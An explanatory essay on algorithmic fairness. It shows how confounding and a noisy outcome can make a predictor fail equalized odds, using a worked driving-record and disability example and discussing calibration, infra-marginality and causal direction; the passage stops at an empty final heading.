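# How confounding breaks equalized odds, and whether the result is discrimination

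## Equalized odds, confounders and causal diagrams

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for systems that make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will default. It requires a system to make errors at the same rates in every group defined by a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as disability, race or sex, that law or morality restricts as a basis for unequal treatment.

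A predictor can fail equalized odds even when the protected attribute has no effect on its output. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) describes a system that estimates accident risk from driving records alone. Disability has no effect on the system's output, yet among drivers who go on to have no accident, it flags a larger share of the disabled ones, because poor driving both worsens records and causes disabilities. Explaining this requires an exact definition of equalized odds and a diagram of which variables cause which.

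### The criterion and its neighbours

Write $A$ for the protected attribute, $Y$ for the actual outcome and $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction. The definition comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*: a predictor satisfies equalized odds if $\hat{Y}$ and $A$ are independent conditional on $Y$,

$$\hat{Y} \perp A \mid Y.$$

Equalized odds means that, among people with the same actual outcome, knowing a person's group doesn't help in guessing which prediction they received. Predictions may still correlate with group membership across the whole population, but only to the extent that the outcome does.

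Most of the discussion concerns yes/no outcomes and yes/no predictions. The distribution of a yes/no prediction has a single free number, the probability of a "yes", so the independence condition boils down to two equations, one for each value of $y$:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \qquad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

For $y=0$, equalized odds requires equal false positive rates across groups, where the false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the predictor flags. For $y=1$, it requires equal true positive rates, the share of people with the outcome whom the predictor flags. A difference between two groups in either rate is an error-rate gap. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, since its false positive rate is 0 and its true positive rate is 1 in every group. A useless predictor that flags everybody also satisfies it, since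 both rates are 1 in every group. The definition also covers numerical scores. If a credit score is independent of $A$ given $Y$, any yes/no rule that applies the same cut-off to everyone's score satisfies equalized odds.

Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which applies only to people with the "advantaged" outcome, such as those who repay their loans. They code that outcome as $Y=1$, so equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. If $Y=1$ instead stands for an accident, the advantaged outcome is $Y=0$, and equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates.

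Demographic parity requires the predictor to flag the same share of every group, regardless of outcomes. Calibration within groups reverses the conditioning in equalized odds by requiring that, among people with the same score, the outcome occurs equally often in every group. The definition in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) also requires that frequency to match the score, so 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 must have the outcome.

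A predictor can easily satisfy equalized odds but fail demographic parity and calibration. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 borrowers, with 200 defaulters in the first and 500 in the second, and a predictor flags 70% of defaulters and 10% of repayers in both. Equalized odds holds, but the predictor flags 220 people in the first group (140 defaulters and 80 repayers) and 400 in the second (350 and 50), so demographic parity fails. Calibration also fails, because about 64% of the flagged borrowers default in the first group and 87.5% in the second.

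### Causal diagrams

Everything so far concerns frequencies. A causal diagram adds assumptions about what produces them. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second for at least one person. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption, because it means there is no direct effect for anyone. The diagram is called a directed acyclic graph because following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. According to the textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024), the diagram must also include every common cause of any two variables in it, even causes that nobody has measured. The arrows don't show whether an effect is helpful or harmful, or how two causes of the same thing combine.

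In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) draw a predictor in such a diagram as a variable with arrows coming in from its inputs and none going out. Saying that disability has no effect on the prediction then means that no path from $A$ to $\hat{Y}$ follows the direction of the arrows at every step.

Variables can correlate even without such a route, depending on what lies between them. The textbook's examples illustrate this well.

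A *confounder* is a common cause. Smoking leads people to carry lighters, and it causes lung cancer:

lighter ← smoking → lung cancer

Carrying a lighter doesn't cause lung cancer, but a researcher who recorded who carried one and checked five years later would find more cancer among the carriers. That correlation is real, and an insurer could use it to predict cancer risk.

A *mediator* is a variable through which one variable affects another. Aspirin lowers the risk of heart disease by reducing the clumping of blood platelets:

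aspirin → platelet clumping → heart disease

Here the correlation between the two ends does reflect cause and effect.

A *collider* is a common effect. Suppose that a genetic variant and smoking both influence the risk of heart disease, and that the variant has no influence on who smokes:

variant → heart disease ← smoking

The variant and smoking are uncorrelated in the whole population, and their shared effect, heart disease, does not make them correlate. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to smoke than those with it, because something else probably caused their disease. Looking only at patients therefore creates a correlation between two unrelated things.

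### Which paths carry correlation

A path is a route between two variables that follows arrows in either direction and visits no variable twice. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only people who have the same value of that variable. Traag and Waltman (2022) point out in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* that many ordinary procedures involve conditioning, such as adding a control to a regression, analysing subgroups separately, or studying only people the police have arrested.

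An open path carries correlation and a blocked one does not. Two things block a path:

- a confounder or mediator on the path, if the analyst conditions on it;
- a collider on the path, if the analyst conditions neither on it nor on anything it affects, directly or indirectly.

A path with neither of these is open. Conditioning on a variable that isn't a collider therefore blocks any path through it. Among non-smokers, carrying a lighter no longer helps to predict cancer, and among people with low platelet clumping, aspirin use no longer helps to predict heart disease. Conditioning on a collider can instead open a path, as it did among the heart patients, and the second rule extends this to a collider's effects. If heart patients take a diuretic, restricting a study to people on the diuretic also makes the variant and smoking correlate.

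If every path between two variables is blocked, the two are independent. The converse, that an open path makes them dependent, needs a small extra assumption called faithfulness, because two influences can cancel exactly. Hernán and Robins give the example of a heart transplant that raises the risk of death in women and lowers it by the same amount in men, with equal numbers of each. Transplant and death are then uncorrelated, even though the diagram has an arrow from one to the other. Hernán and Robins regard such exact cancellation as rare and assume faithfulness through most of their book, so it is usually safe to read an open path as a correlation.

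A variable is a collider or a confounder only relative to a particular path, which is where intuition tends to go wrong. In another of the textbook's examples, a health-conscious personality leads women both to exercise and to see the doctor for smear tests, while a pre-cancerous lesion affects the test result and causes cervical cancer:

exercise ← personality → smear test ← lesion → cancer

The smear test is a collider here, so the path is blocked unless we control for the test. Adding an arrow from the test to exercise creates another path, exercise ← smear test ← lesion → cancer, on which the test is a mediator. Controlling for the test blocks this new path but opens the original one. Controlling for more variables therefore may not remove an unwanted correlation.

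A backdoor path is one that begins with an arrow pointing into the variable of interest, so it cannot transmit any effect of that variable. Such a path connects the lighter and the cancer. A non-causal path between a protected attribute and a prediction is called a spurious path, which does not imply any doubt about the correlation.

### Conditioning on an effect of the confounder

Often the analyst has no measurement of the confounder, only of something it affects. Suppose nobody recorded smoking, but somebody noted who had stained fingers. Stained fingers are an effect of smoking and are not on the path from lighters to cancer, so by the rule above, conditioning on them leaves that path open. The statistics blog post *Barren proxies* (2013) calls a variable a barren proxy if the confounder affects it and it affects neither of the two variables under study. Conditioning on a barren proxy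 does not, in general, remove the confounding.

It usually removes some. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 people, half smoke. Of the smokers, 80% carry a lighter and 75% have stained fingers, compared with 20% and 25% of the non-smokers. Within each group, carrying a lighter is unrelated to having stained fingers.

| People compared | Smokers among lighter carriers | Smokers among the rest | Difference |
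|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Stained fingers only | 92% | 43% | 49 points |
| Unstained fingers only | 57% | 8% | 49 points |

If cancer risk depends only on smoking, the difference in cancer risk between carriers and non-carriers shrinks in the same proportion, by a little under a fifth. A more accurate proxy for smoking would shrink it further. If every smoker had stained fingers and nobody else did, conditioning on stains would block the path completely, but any imperfect proxy leaves some of the difference.

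The same reasoning applies when the unrecorded variable is a mediator. Baer and colleagues imagine an advertiser who predicts clicks on a programming job advertisement from visits to a programming website. Gender affects whether a user is a programmer, and being a programmer affects both the visits and the clicks. Gender and the prediction still correlate among users who clicked, and among users who did not, because a click is only a rough sign of being a programmer.

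An effect of the confounder that lies *on* the path is another matter. Suppose atherosclerosis, a hardening of the arteries, causes both heart disease and stroke, and doctors prescribe aspirin for heart disease:

aspirin ← heart disease ← atherosclerosis → stroke

Heart disease is a mediator on this path. Conditioning on it blocks the path entirely, even if nobody ever measured the atherosclerosis.

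### Observing, intervening and observational criteria

Conditioning selects people and leaves the world as it was. An intervention changes the world: somebody sets a variable to a value, whatever its usual causes would have produced. The standard notation is $do(V=v)$. In the diagram, the intervention deletes every arrow into $V$ and leaves the arrows out of it alone. Equivalently, one can write each variable as an equation in its direct causes plus chance, for instance

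$$\text{lighter} = f(\text{smoking}, \text{chance}),$$

and an intervention replaces that one equation with $\text{lighter} = 1$ while every other equation stands.

In the population of 2,000, observing that someone carries a lighter raises the probability that they smoke from 50% to 80%, which also raises their expected cancer risk. Giving everybody a lighter makes all 2,000 people carriers, but half of them still smoke and nobody's cancer risk changes. So $\Pr(\text{cancer} \mid \text{lighter}=1)$ exceeds $\Pr(\text{cancer} \mid do(\text{lighter}=1))$, and the excess comes entirely through the backdoor path that the intervention cuts. Giving everybody aspirin, by contrast, would change the rate of heart disease, because the intervention leaves the arrow out of aspirin intact. A randomised trial works on the same principle, because a coin flip, rather than anything about the patients, decides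 who gets the treatment.

Kilbertus and colleagues call a fairness criterion observational if it depends only on the joint distribution of the prediction $\hat{Y}$, the protected attribute $A$, the input features and the outcome $Y$. The joint distribution describes how often each combination of values occurs. Hardt and colleagues use a narrower class, which they call oblivious, that also excludes the features. For yes/no variables, the joint distribution can then be recorded as eight counts, one for each combination of $A$, $Y$ and $\hat{Y}$. Equalized odds, equal opportunity, demographic parity and calibration within groups are all oblivious, so anyone with the eight counts can check a yes/no predictor against them without a causal diagram. A requirement that $\hat{Y}$ have the same distribution under $do(A=0)$ as under $do(A=1)$ is not observational, because whether a predictor meets it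 depends on the causal diagram as well as the joint distribution.

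## The driving-record example in numbers

In the driving example from Ritov and colleagues, driving ability affects a driver's record, which is the predictor's only input. Driving ability also affects whether the driver will have an accident and whether the driver is disabled, because poor drivers tend to have accidents and accidents cause disabilities.

disability ← ability → record → prediction

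ability → accident

The first line is a spurious path from disability to the prediction. Ability is a confounder on this path and the record is a mediator. There is no collider, so the path is open unless we condition on ability or the record. Equalized odds conditions only on the accident, which is an effect of ability and lies off the path. Disability and the prediction therefore still correlate among drivers with the same outcome, so the predictor fails equalized odds.

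Ritov and colleagues nevertheless call the prediction "intuitively non-discriminatory", because disability has no causal effect on it and the predictor does not penalise good drivers who are disabled. They conclude that equalized odds is too strict here and propose a replacement, equalized counterfactual odds, that ignores backdoor paths like this one.

One of the two reasons can hold without the other. If the crash that disables a driver also goes on the driver's record, the crash is a second common cause of disability and a bad record. Good drivers disabled by a crash will then have worse records than other good drivers, and the predictor would penalise them even though disability had no effect on its output. The diagram rules this out because it has to include every common cause, and ability is the only one in it. The example makes most sense if the record lists traffic offences but not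 crashes.

### A population of 1,000 drivers

Ritov and colleagues give no numbers. The figures below are an illustration, not data.

| | Good drivers | Poor drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 800 | 200 |
| Share who are disabled | 5% | 30% |
| Share with a blemished record | 10% | 70% |
| Share who will have an accident | 10% | 40% |

Disability, blemished records and accidents are independent given driving ability. Among good drivers, for example, disabled drivers have blemished records and accidents exactly as often as others do. The predictor flags every driver with a blemished record. A flag marks a raised risk of an accident rather than a forecast of one, since most flagged drivers won't crash.

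Multiplying the shares gives the expected number of drivers of each kind. There are 200 poor drivers, of whom 30%, or 60, are disabled. Of those 60, 40% will have an accident, which makes 24, and 70% of the 24 have a blemished record, which makes 16.8. (Fractions of a driver are harmless here, as these are averages over many such populations.) The other cells come out the same way:

| | All | Accident, flagged | Accident, not flagged | No accident, flagged | No accident, not flagged |
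|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled, good | 40 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 32.4 |
| Disabled, poor | 60 | 16.8 | 7.2 | 25.2 | 10.8 |
| **All disabled** | **100** | **17.2** | **10.8** | **28.8** | **43.2** |
| Other, good | 760 | 7.6 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 615.6 |
| Other, poor | 140 | 39.2 | 16.8 | 58.8 | 25.2 |
| **All others** | **900** | **46.8** | **85.2** | **127.2** | **640.8** |

The two rows in bold hold the eight counts needed to check equalized odds.

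Among the disabled, 72 drivers will have no accident, and the predictor flags 28.8 of them. Among the others, 768 will have no accident, and it flags 127.2. The false positive rates are

$$\frac{28.8}{72} = 40\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{127.2}{768} \approx 16.6\%.$$

Of the 28 disabled drivers who will have an accident, the predictor flags 17.2, and of the 132 others, 46.8. The true positive rates are

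$$\frac{17.2}{28} \approx 61.4\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{46.8}{132} \approx 35.5\%.$$

The predictor violates equalized odds by a wide margin on both error rates. It is more than twice as likely to flag a disabled driver who will never have an accident as a non-disabled driver who will never have one. It misses nearly two thirds of the accidents among non-disabled drivers, but fewer than two fifths among disabled drivers. An auditor who saw only the eight counts could easily suspect that the predictor was harsher on disabled people.

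Conditioning on the accident removes only a little of the correlation. Across the whole population, the predictor flags 46% of disabled drivers and 19.3% of the others, a difference of 26.7 points. The difference is 23.4 points among drivers without an accident and 26.0 among drivers with one. Most of the confounding remains because an accident is a poor proxy for ability.

### The same drivers, sorted by ability

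The gap disappears when we compare drivers of the same ability. The predictor flags 4 of the 40 good disabled drivers and 76 of the 760 other good drivers, which is 10% of each group. It flags 42 of the 60 poor disabled drivers and 98 of the 140 other poor drivers, which is 70% of each group. These rates stay the same if we further split the drivers by whether they have an accident.

So each error rate is just a mixture of 10% and 70%, and the only thing that varies is how many poor drivers are in the mixture:

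$$\Pr(\text{flag} \mid A, Y) = 10\% + 60\% \times \Pr(\text{poor} \mid A, Y).$$

Half of the accident-free disabled drivers are poor (36 of 72), so their false positive rate is $10\% + 30\% = 40\%$. Only 84 of the 768 other accident-free drivers are poor, about 11%, so their false positive rate is 16.6%. The true positive rates are calculated the same way, using the share of poor drivers among those who have accidents, which is 86% for disabled drivers and 42% for the others.

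No driver in the table therefore has a 40% chance of being flagged. Each driver's chance is 10% or 70%, depending on ability, and 40% is an average over the two kinds of driver. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, makes a closely related objection to complaints based on false positive rates. Someone wrongly flagged might complain that their group's higher false positive rate shows they were unfairly at greater risk of the error. Long replies that this wrongly equates the false positive rate with a person's risk of error. The reply works in the driving example, because a good disabled driver runs the same risk of a flag as any other good driver and so has no complaint of this kind.

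Psychologists who study selection tests had found much the same pattern before the recent work on algorithms. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) considers a test on which people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. Such a test generally isn't equally accurate in every group if the groups differ in ability, although the paper reports that several of the authors' colleagues expected it to be. In one of its examples, every candidate is good enough to deserve a place. In the weaker group 80% are moderately good and 20% very good, and in the stronger group the proportions are reversed. In both groups, the test wrongly rejects about 16% of moderately good candidates and 2% of very good ones. It therefore wrongly rejects 13% of the weaker group and 5% of the stronger. As with the drivers, the gap arises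 only because the groups contain different proportions of each kind of person.

Borsboom and colleagues also proved the direction of the differences when the groups have the same spread of the measured trait but different averages. The group with the higher average has a higher true positive rate, a higher false positive rate, and a larger share of selected people who deserved selection. If the trait is bad driving, the disabled drivers are that group, and all three directions match the table. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, later corrected the result for groups with unequal spreads and extended it well beyond the bell curves that the original proof assumed.

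The theorem doesn't quite cover the driving example. For Borsboom and colleagues, a person deserves selection if their ability is above some line, so a perfect test would make no errors and the groups' error rates would be equal. In the driving example, the outcome is an accident, which depends partly on luck. A predictor that measured ability perfectly and flagged exactly the poor drivers would have false positive rates of 50% for the disabled and about 11% for the others, and true positive rates of 86% and 42%. Both gaps are wider than the ones the driving record produces, so a better record would make this violation of equalized odds worse.

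### What calibration says

So far the disabled drivers look like the ones with a grievance. Calibration within groups suggests the reverse.

Overall, 64 of the 220 drivers with a blemished record will have an accident, or 29%, as will 96 of the 780 with a clean record, or 12%. Suppose the predictor reports these two figures as risk scores instead of simply flagging people. They are correct for the population as a whole. Within the groups they are not:

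| | Score | Accidents among disabled drivers | Accidents among other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blemished record | 29% | 37% (17.2 of 46) | 27% (46.8 of 174) |
| Clean record | 12% | 20% (10.8 of 54) | 12% (85.2 of 726) |

Disabled drivers have more accidents than their score implies, whatever their record. An insurer that set premiums by these scores would expect about 20 accidents among the 100 disabled drivers but would pay for 28. The other 900 drivers would be charged for about 140 accidents but have 132. By this standard, the predictor favours disabled drivers, and non-disabled drivers would subsidise them.

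The two complaints have a single source. Accident rates are also mixtures, this time of the 10% risk of good drivers and the 40% risk of poor ones:

$$\Pr(\text{accident} \mid A, \text{record}) = 10\% + 30\% \times \Pr(\text{poor} \mid A, \text{record}).$$

Among drivers with blemished records, 91% of the disabled and 56% of the others are poor drivers. Among those with clean records, the shares are 33% and 6%. The share of poor drivers is also higher among the disabled when we compare people with the same outcome. As a result, the predictor flags disabled drivers more often than others with the same outcome, which makes it look harsh. Disabled drivers also have accidents more often than others with the same record, which makes it look lenient. The predictor treats two drivers of equal ability the same way, so neither comparison reflects a difference in how it treats them.

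Borsboom and colleagues describe the second effect in testing, where it is called Kelley's paradox. Even if a test gives people of equal ability the same expected score, people with equal scores differ in expected ability when they come from groups with different averages. A high score in a group with a low average is more likely to be partly due to luck, so the best estimate of the person's ability is lower.

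There is little hope of a predictor that satisfies both criteria, because accidents happen to 28% of the disabled drivers and 14.7% of the others. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when the outcome is more common in one group, a score cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive value at the same cut-off unless it predicts the outcome perfectly. Equal predictive value means that flagged people have the outcome equally often in each group. The driving record has neither property. The imaginary predictor that measures ability perfectly would have equal predictive value, since 40% of the drivers it flagged in each group would have accidents. Its scores would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would have the widest error-rate gaps.

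### Letting the predictor use disability

A simple way to calibrate the scores without measuring ability is to take disability into account and report each group's own accident rate, which is 37% or 20% for disabled drivers and 27% or 12% for the others. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend this approach in general in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They argue for making the most accurate risk estimates possible, using protected attributes where those help, and then treating people with similar estimates alike.

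Corbett-Davies and Goel's main evidence concerns COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Because the score does not account for sex, it overstates women's risk. A judge who relied on it would detain relatively safe women while releasing more dangerous men. Corbett-Davies and Goel regard this as discrimination *against* women, and the remedy is to include sex among the predictor's inputs.

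In the driving example the same remedy helps the non-disabled, and only a little. Scores that use disability are more accurate, in the sense that the average squared difference between score and outcome (counting an accident as 1 and no accident as 0) falls from 0.1296 to 0.1288. For good disabled drivers the change is much larger, and it goes the wrong way:

| | Score from record alone | Score from record and disability | True risk of a good driver |
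|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled, blemished record | 29% | 37% | 10% |
| Disabled, clean record | 12% | 20% | 10% |
| Other, blemished record | 29% | 27% | 10% |
| Other, clean record | 12% | 12% | 10% |

Good drivers have a true risk of 10%, whether or not they are disabled. When the predictor uses only the driving record, their average score is 14% in both groups. When it also uses disability, the average rises to about 22% for good disabled drivers and falls to 13% for other good drivers. The accidents of poor disabled drivers raise the scores of good disabled drivers only because both belong to the same group.

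The effect on decisions can be even larger. Suppose an insurer considers a missed accident five times as bad as a needless flag. It should then flag anyone whose risk is above one in six. Using the record alone, it flags drivers with blemished records, as before. Using disability as well, it also flags disabled drivers with clean records, whose score is 20%, so it flags every disabled driver. The insurer is better off by its own weighting, because the 54 additional flags catch 10.8 accidents, which count as much as 54 needless flags, and only 43.2 of the additional flags are needless. But 36 of those 54 drivers are good drivers with clean records. The insurer now flags all good disabled drivers and 10% of other good drivers. The false positive rate for disabled drivers rises from 40% to 100%.

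Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means using a protected attribute to pursue an unprejudiced goal, such as setting accurate premiums. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention car insurers that charge men more because men have more accidents. How bad it is may depend on what the prediction is for. Borsboom and colleagues quote the statistician Howard Wainer, who distinguishes tests that measure from tests that work as contests. A doctor making a diagnosis should use whatever information improves it, including group membership. In a contest for a place, Wainer thinks it wrong to prefer one of two people with equal scores because of their group. Borsboom and colleagues tend to agree, though they warn that ignoring group membership has its own drawbacks. For instance, it may increase prejudice if people notice more failures among the accepted members of a minority.

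It is easy to read too much into a calibrated score, because the risk we assign a driver depends on the group we put them in. A good disabled driver with a blemished record has a 29% risk as someone with a blemished record; 37% as a disabled person with a blemished record; and 10% as a good driver. Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. Hu (2024) replies in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that everybody belongs to many groups, each with its own accident rate, and that calibration within one group shows what a person's score means only if that is the right group to put them in. This is the reference class problem, an old puzzle in probability theory. Calibration doesn't establish that disability is the right class, and in this example it isn't, because once we know a driver's ability, knowing whether they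 are disabled doesn't help us predict their risk. Hu's point also applies to the false positive rate, which describes a group and not any particular member of it.

The insurer doesn't know anyone's ability, and 37% is the best estimate it can make from what it does know. That estimate is a good reason to expect more accidents among such drivers, but it doesn't follow that a good driver has been treated fairly.

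### Which drivers are alike

Most people accept that like cases should be treated alike, but they disagree about which people are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that the principle doesn't settle disputes like this one, because people can appeal to it in support of either equal error rates or equal predictive value.

Ritov and colleagues build this choice into their general definition of non-discrimination, conditional parity. Among people who share some further characteristic, decisions must have the same distribution in every protected group, and whoever uses the definition must specify the characteristic. A woman who complains that her employer pays her less than men in the same position has chosen position, and so accepts that other positions may pay differently. The choice can reverse which group appears to be favoured. In 1973 the graduate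 division at Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but a comparison within departments found a small bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to more competitive departments.

For the driving predictor, conditional parity holds if the shared characteristic is ability and fails if it is the outcome. It also holds if the characteristic is the record, since everyone with the same record gets the same prediction. But almost any predictor would pass if we compared only people with the same inputs, including one that used only postcodes, however closely postcodes tracked race. So besides making the gap disappear, the characteristic must be one that we have reason to think justifies a difference in treatment.

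Ability seems a good basis for comparing drivers, since it determines how dangerous they are and is what the record is supposed to reveal. Outcomes depend partly on luck, and a poor driver has a 60% chance of avoiding an accident. But people can eventually observe outcomes, whereas the claim that the predictor treats equal ability equally depends on a variable that nobody in the example has measured. The 28.8 disabled drivers who are flagged but never have an accident are also harmed, whether or not disability explains the flag. Half of the accident-free disabled drivers are poor drivers, compared with one in nine of the other accident-free drivers. Whether this justifies flagging them more often depends on whether avoiding an accident is enough to make two drivers alike, or whether they must also drive equally well.

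## When confounding produces unequal error rates, and why data alone cannot show it

Confounding alone does not break equalized odds. Suppose the 1,000 drivers from the previous section have the same disabilities and records, but now every poor driver will have an accident and no good driver will. Ability is still a common cause of disability and the driving record, and the predictor still flags 46% of disabled drivers and 19.3% of the others. Yet equalized odds holds exactly. Everyone who has an accident is now a poor driver, so the true positive rate is 70% in both groups, and everyone who avoids one is a good driver, so the false positive rate is 10% in both groups.

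### The outcome has to be a noisy sign of ability

The difference is in how well accidents indicate ability. When accidents match ability perfectly, drivers with the same outcome also have the same ability, so comparing them blocks the path from disability to the record. With the original accident rates, some poor drivers avoid accidents by luck, and they make up a larger share of accident-free disabled drivers than of accident-free drivers without disabilities.

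Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $g$ be the accident rate of good drivers and $b$ that of poor drivers. Among accident-free drivers in either group, the odds of being poor are

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{poor}\mid A,\text{no accident})}{\Pr(\text{good}\mid A,\text{no accident})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{poor}\mid A)}{\Pr(\text{good}\mid A)}\times\frac{1-b}{1-g}.$$

In the original example, the last factor is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. It lowers the odds from 1.5 to 1 for disabled drivers and from 0.18 to 0.12 for the others. Both groups' odds shrink in the same proportion, so unequal odds stay unequal unless the factor is zero. Among drivers who have accidents, the corresponding factor is $b/g$, which is 4 in the original example. The groups become alike only if $g$ is zero.

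An error-rate gap in this example therefore needs three things. The groups must contain different shares of poor drivers, the predictor must flag poor drivers at a different rate from good ones, and the outcome must leave some doubt about ability. The table varies only the doubt:

| Accident rate, good / poor drivers | False positive rate, disabled / others | True positive rate, disabled / others |
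|---|---|---|
| 16% / 16% | 46.0% / 19.3% | 46.0% / 19.3% |
| 10% / 40% (original) | 40.0% / 16.6% | 61.4% / 35.5% |
| 5% / 80% | 24.4% / 12.2% | 67.6% / 54.8% |
| 1% / 99% | 10.9% / 10.1% | 69.6% / 66.9% |
| 0% / 100% | 10.0% / 10.0% | 70.0% / 70.0% |
| 10% / 100% | 10.0% / 10.0% | 66.3% / 48.9% |

In the top row, accidents are pure luck, so conditioning on them leaves both gaps equal to the gap in the whole population. In the bottom row, every poor driver crashes, so avoiding an accident proves that a driver is good, but having one doesn't prove that a driver is poor. The false positive rates are therefore equal, but the true positive rates differ. If we count avoiding an accident as the advantaged outcome, this predictor would satisfy equal opportunity but fail equalized odds.

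Inputs can almost never predict a real outcome with certainty. Baer and colleagues argue that predictors generally use inputs that come before the outcome, and that the outcome also depends on chance events that no input reflects. Conditioning on the outcome then fails to block the paths between the protected attribute and the inputs. Their argument does not require a confounder. In their standard diagram, the protected attribute affects the inputs, which affect the outcome, yet equalized odds still fails. So a confounder is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap in error rates. The gap comes from any open path between the protected attribute and the inputs, combined with a noisy outcome.

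Baer and colleagues suggest conditioning on the "signal", the part of the outcome that a person's features, rather than chance, determine. If ability counts as a feature, a driver's signal is a risk of 10% or 40%, and the record-based predictor passes the test because it treats drivers with the same risk alike. They acknowledge that the signal is generally unknown in practice.

### Infra-marginality

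Economists who study discrimination by police officers, lenders and employers call this problem *infra-marginality*. Suppose a decision-maker acts on everyone whose risk exceeds some cut-off. The people close to the cut-off are at the margin, and comparing their risk across groups shows whether every group faces the same standard. An error rate is an average that also includes people far from the margin, so it depends on how risk is distributed within the group as well as on the cut-off. Error rates can therefore differ between groups that face the same standard.

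*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) describes this as confounding. In its example, an employer applies the same hiring bar to everyone's true qualifications. The people hired from each group can still differ in average performance because the groups' qualifications are distributed differently, and an outside auditor often cannot observe those distributions.

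For false positive rates the dependence is easy to write down. If $r$ is a person's risk and the decision-maker flags everyone with $r>t$, then

$$\text{false positive rate in group } a=\frac{E\big[(1-r)\,\mathbf{1}\{r>t\}\mid A=a\big]}{E\big[1-r\mid A=a\big]}.$$

The numerator is the share of the group who exceed the cut-off but escape the outcome, and the denominator is the share who escape it, whatever their risk. The cut-off $t$ is the same for everyone, so any difference in the rate between groups comes from the distribution of $r$. If every risk is either 0 or 1, nobody above the cut-off escapes the outcome, and the false positive rate is zero in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention this case as the exception to their argument. This is the noise condition again, since a risk strictly between 0 and 1 means that the outcome depends partly on chance.

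The driving predictor fits this description. If an insurer knew both record and disability, it could flag every driver with an estimated risk above 25%. It would then flag exactly the drivers with blemished records, since nobody with a clean record has an estimated risk above 20%. The insurer would apply one cut-off to everyone and produce the same error-rate gaps as before.

In a 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three new co-authors use real data on about 15,000 American adults to estimate diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race. About 11% of the Asian Americans and 9% of the White Americans have diabetes. If doctors screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, they screen 79% of the Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of the White Americans without it. Both groups face the same cut-off, and the 12-point gap comes from the shapes of their risk distributions.

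The same paper proves that this is the normal case. If the best cut-off lies strictly between 0 and 1, then for almost every set of group risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each person has equal false positive rates. Here "almost every" means that exceptions exist, but drawing risk distributions at random would produce one with probability zero. The theorem covers risks that vary continuously, so it does not apply to the drivers whose accidents match their ability exactly, because they have only a few distinct levels of risk.

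A higher false positive rate in one group could therefore mean that the group faces a lower cut-off, which would be discrimination, or that its members have higher risks. Corbett-Davies and Goel make this point about error rates generally, and add that a gap needn't mean the predictor has worse information about one group. In the Broward County data, a model for predicting violent reoffending ranks Black defendants by risk about as accurately as it ranks White defendants, yet its false positive rate for Black defendants is much higher.

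Someone who could see the cut-offs and the risk estimates could tell which of the two explanations is right, but not why the risk distributions differ. Infra-marginality arises whatever the reason for the difference, and confounding is only one possible reason.

### The same table with one arrow reversed

In the story so far, poor driving causes disability. Suppose instead that the disability is impaired sight, which makes people drive worse:

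disability → ability → record → prediction

ability → accident

Ability is now a mediator between disability and the record. Choosing the right rates for this story reproduces the original table exactly:

| | Poor driving causes disability | Impaired sight causes poor driving |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% of drivers are poor | 10% of drivers are disabled |
| Effect | 30% of poor and 5% of good drivers become disabled | 60% of disabled and 15.6% of other drivers are poor |
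| Poor disabled drivers | 1,000 × 20% × 30% = 60 | 1,000 × 10% × 60% = 60 |
| Other poor drivers | 1,000 × 20% × 70% = 140 | 1,000 × 90% × 15.6% = 140 |

Records and accidents depend on ability just as before, so every other cell matches too. The trick works for any numbers, because a joint probability can be split up in either order:

$$\Pr(\text{ability})\,\Pr(\text{disability}\mid\text{ability})=\Pr(\text{disability})\,\Pr(\text{ability}\mid\text{disability}).$$

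An observational criterion depends only on the joint distribution, so its result must be the same in both stories. More data of the same kind would not help tell them apart. Even an auditor who had measured every driver's ability perfectly would see the same frequencies in both.

The two stories differ in what would happen if someone changed which drivers are disabled. If poor driving causes disability, making every driver disabled would not change their ability or records, and the predictor would flag 22% of them, as it does now. If impaired sight causes poor driving, the predictor would flag 46% of drivers if all had the disability and 19.3% if none did. In the second case, disability affects the prediction, so the main reason Ritov and colleagues gave for calling the prediction non-discriminatory does not apply, though this does not settle whether the prediction is unfair.

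Much therefore depends on the direction of a causal arrow, which the data cannot show. Baer and colleagues discuss a variant of the driving example in which a driver's personality affects their religion, their traffic tickets and their accidents. They conclude that an insurer may freely use the tickets, because religion has no effect on them. Somebody who thinks that religion shapes personality would reverse that arrow and could not draw the same conclusion, though they would expect the same statistics as Baer and colleagues.

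### Selection into the data

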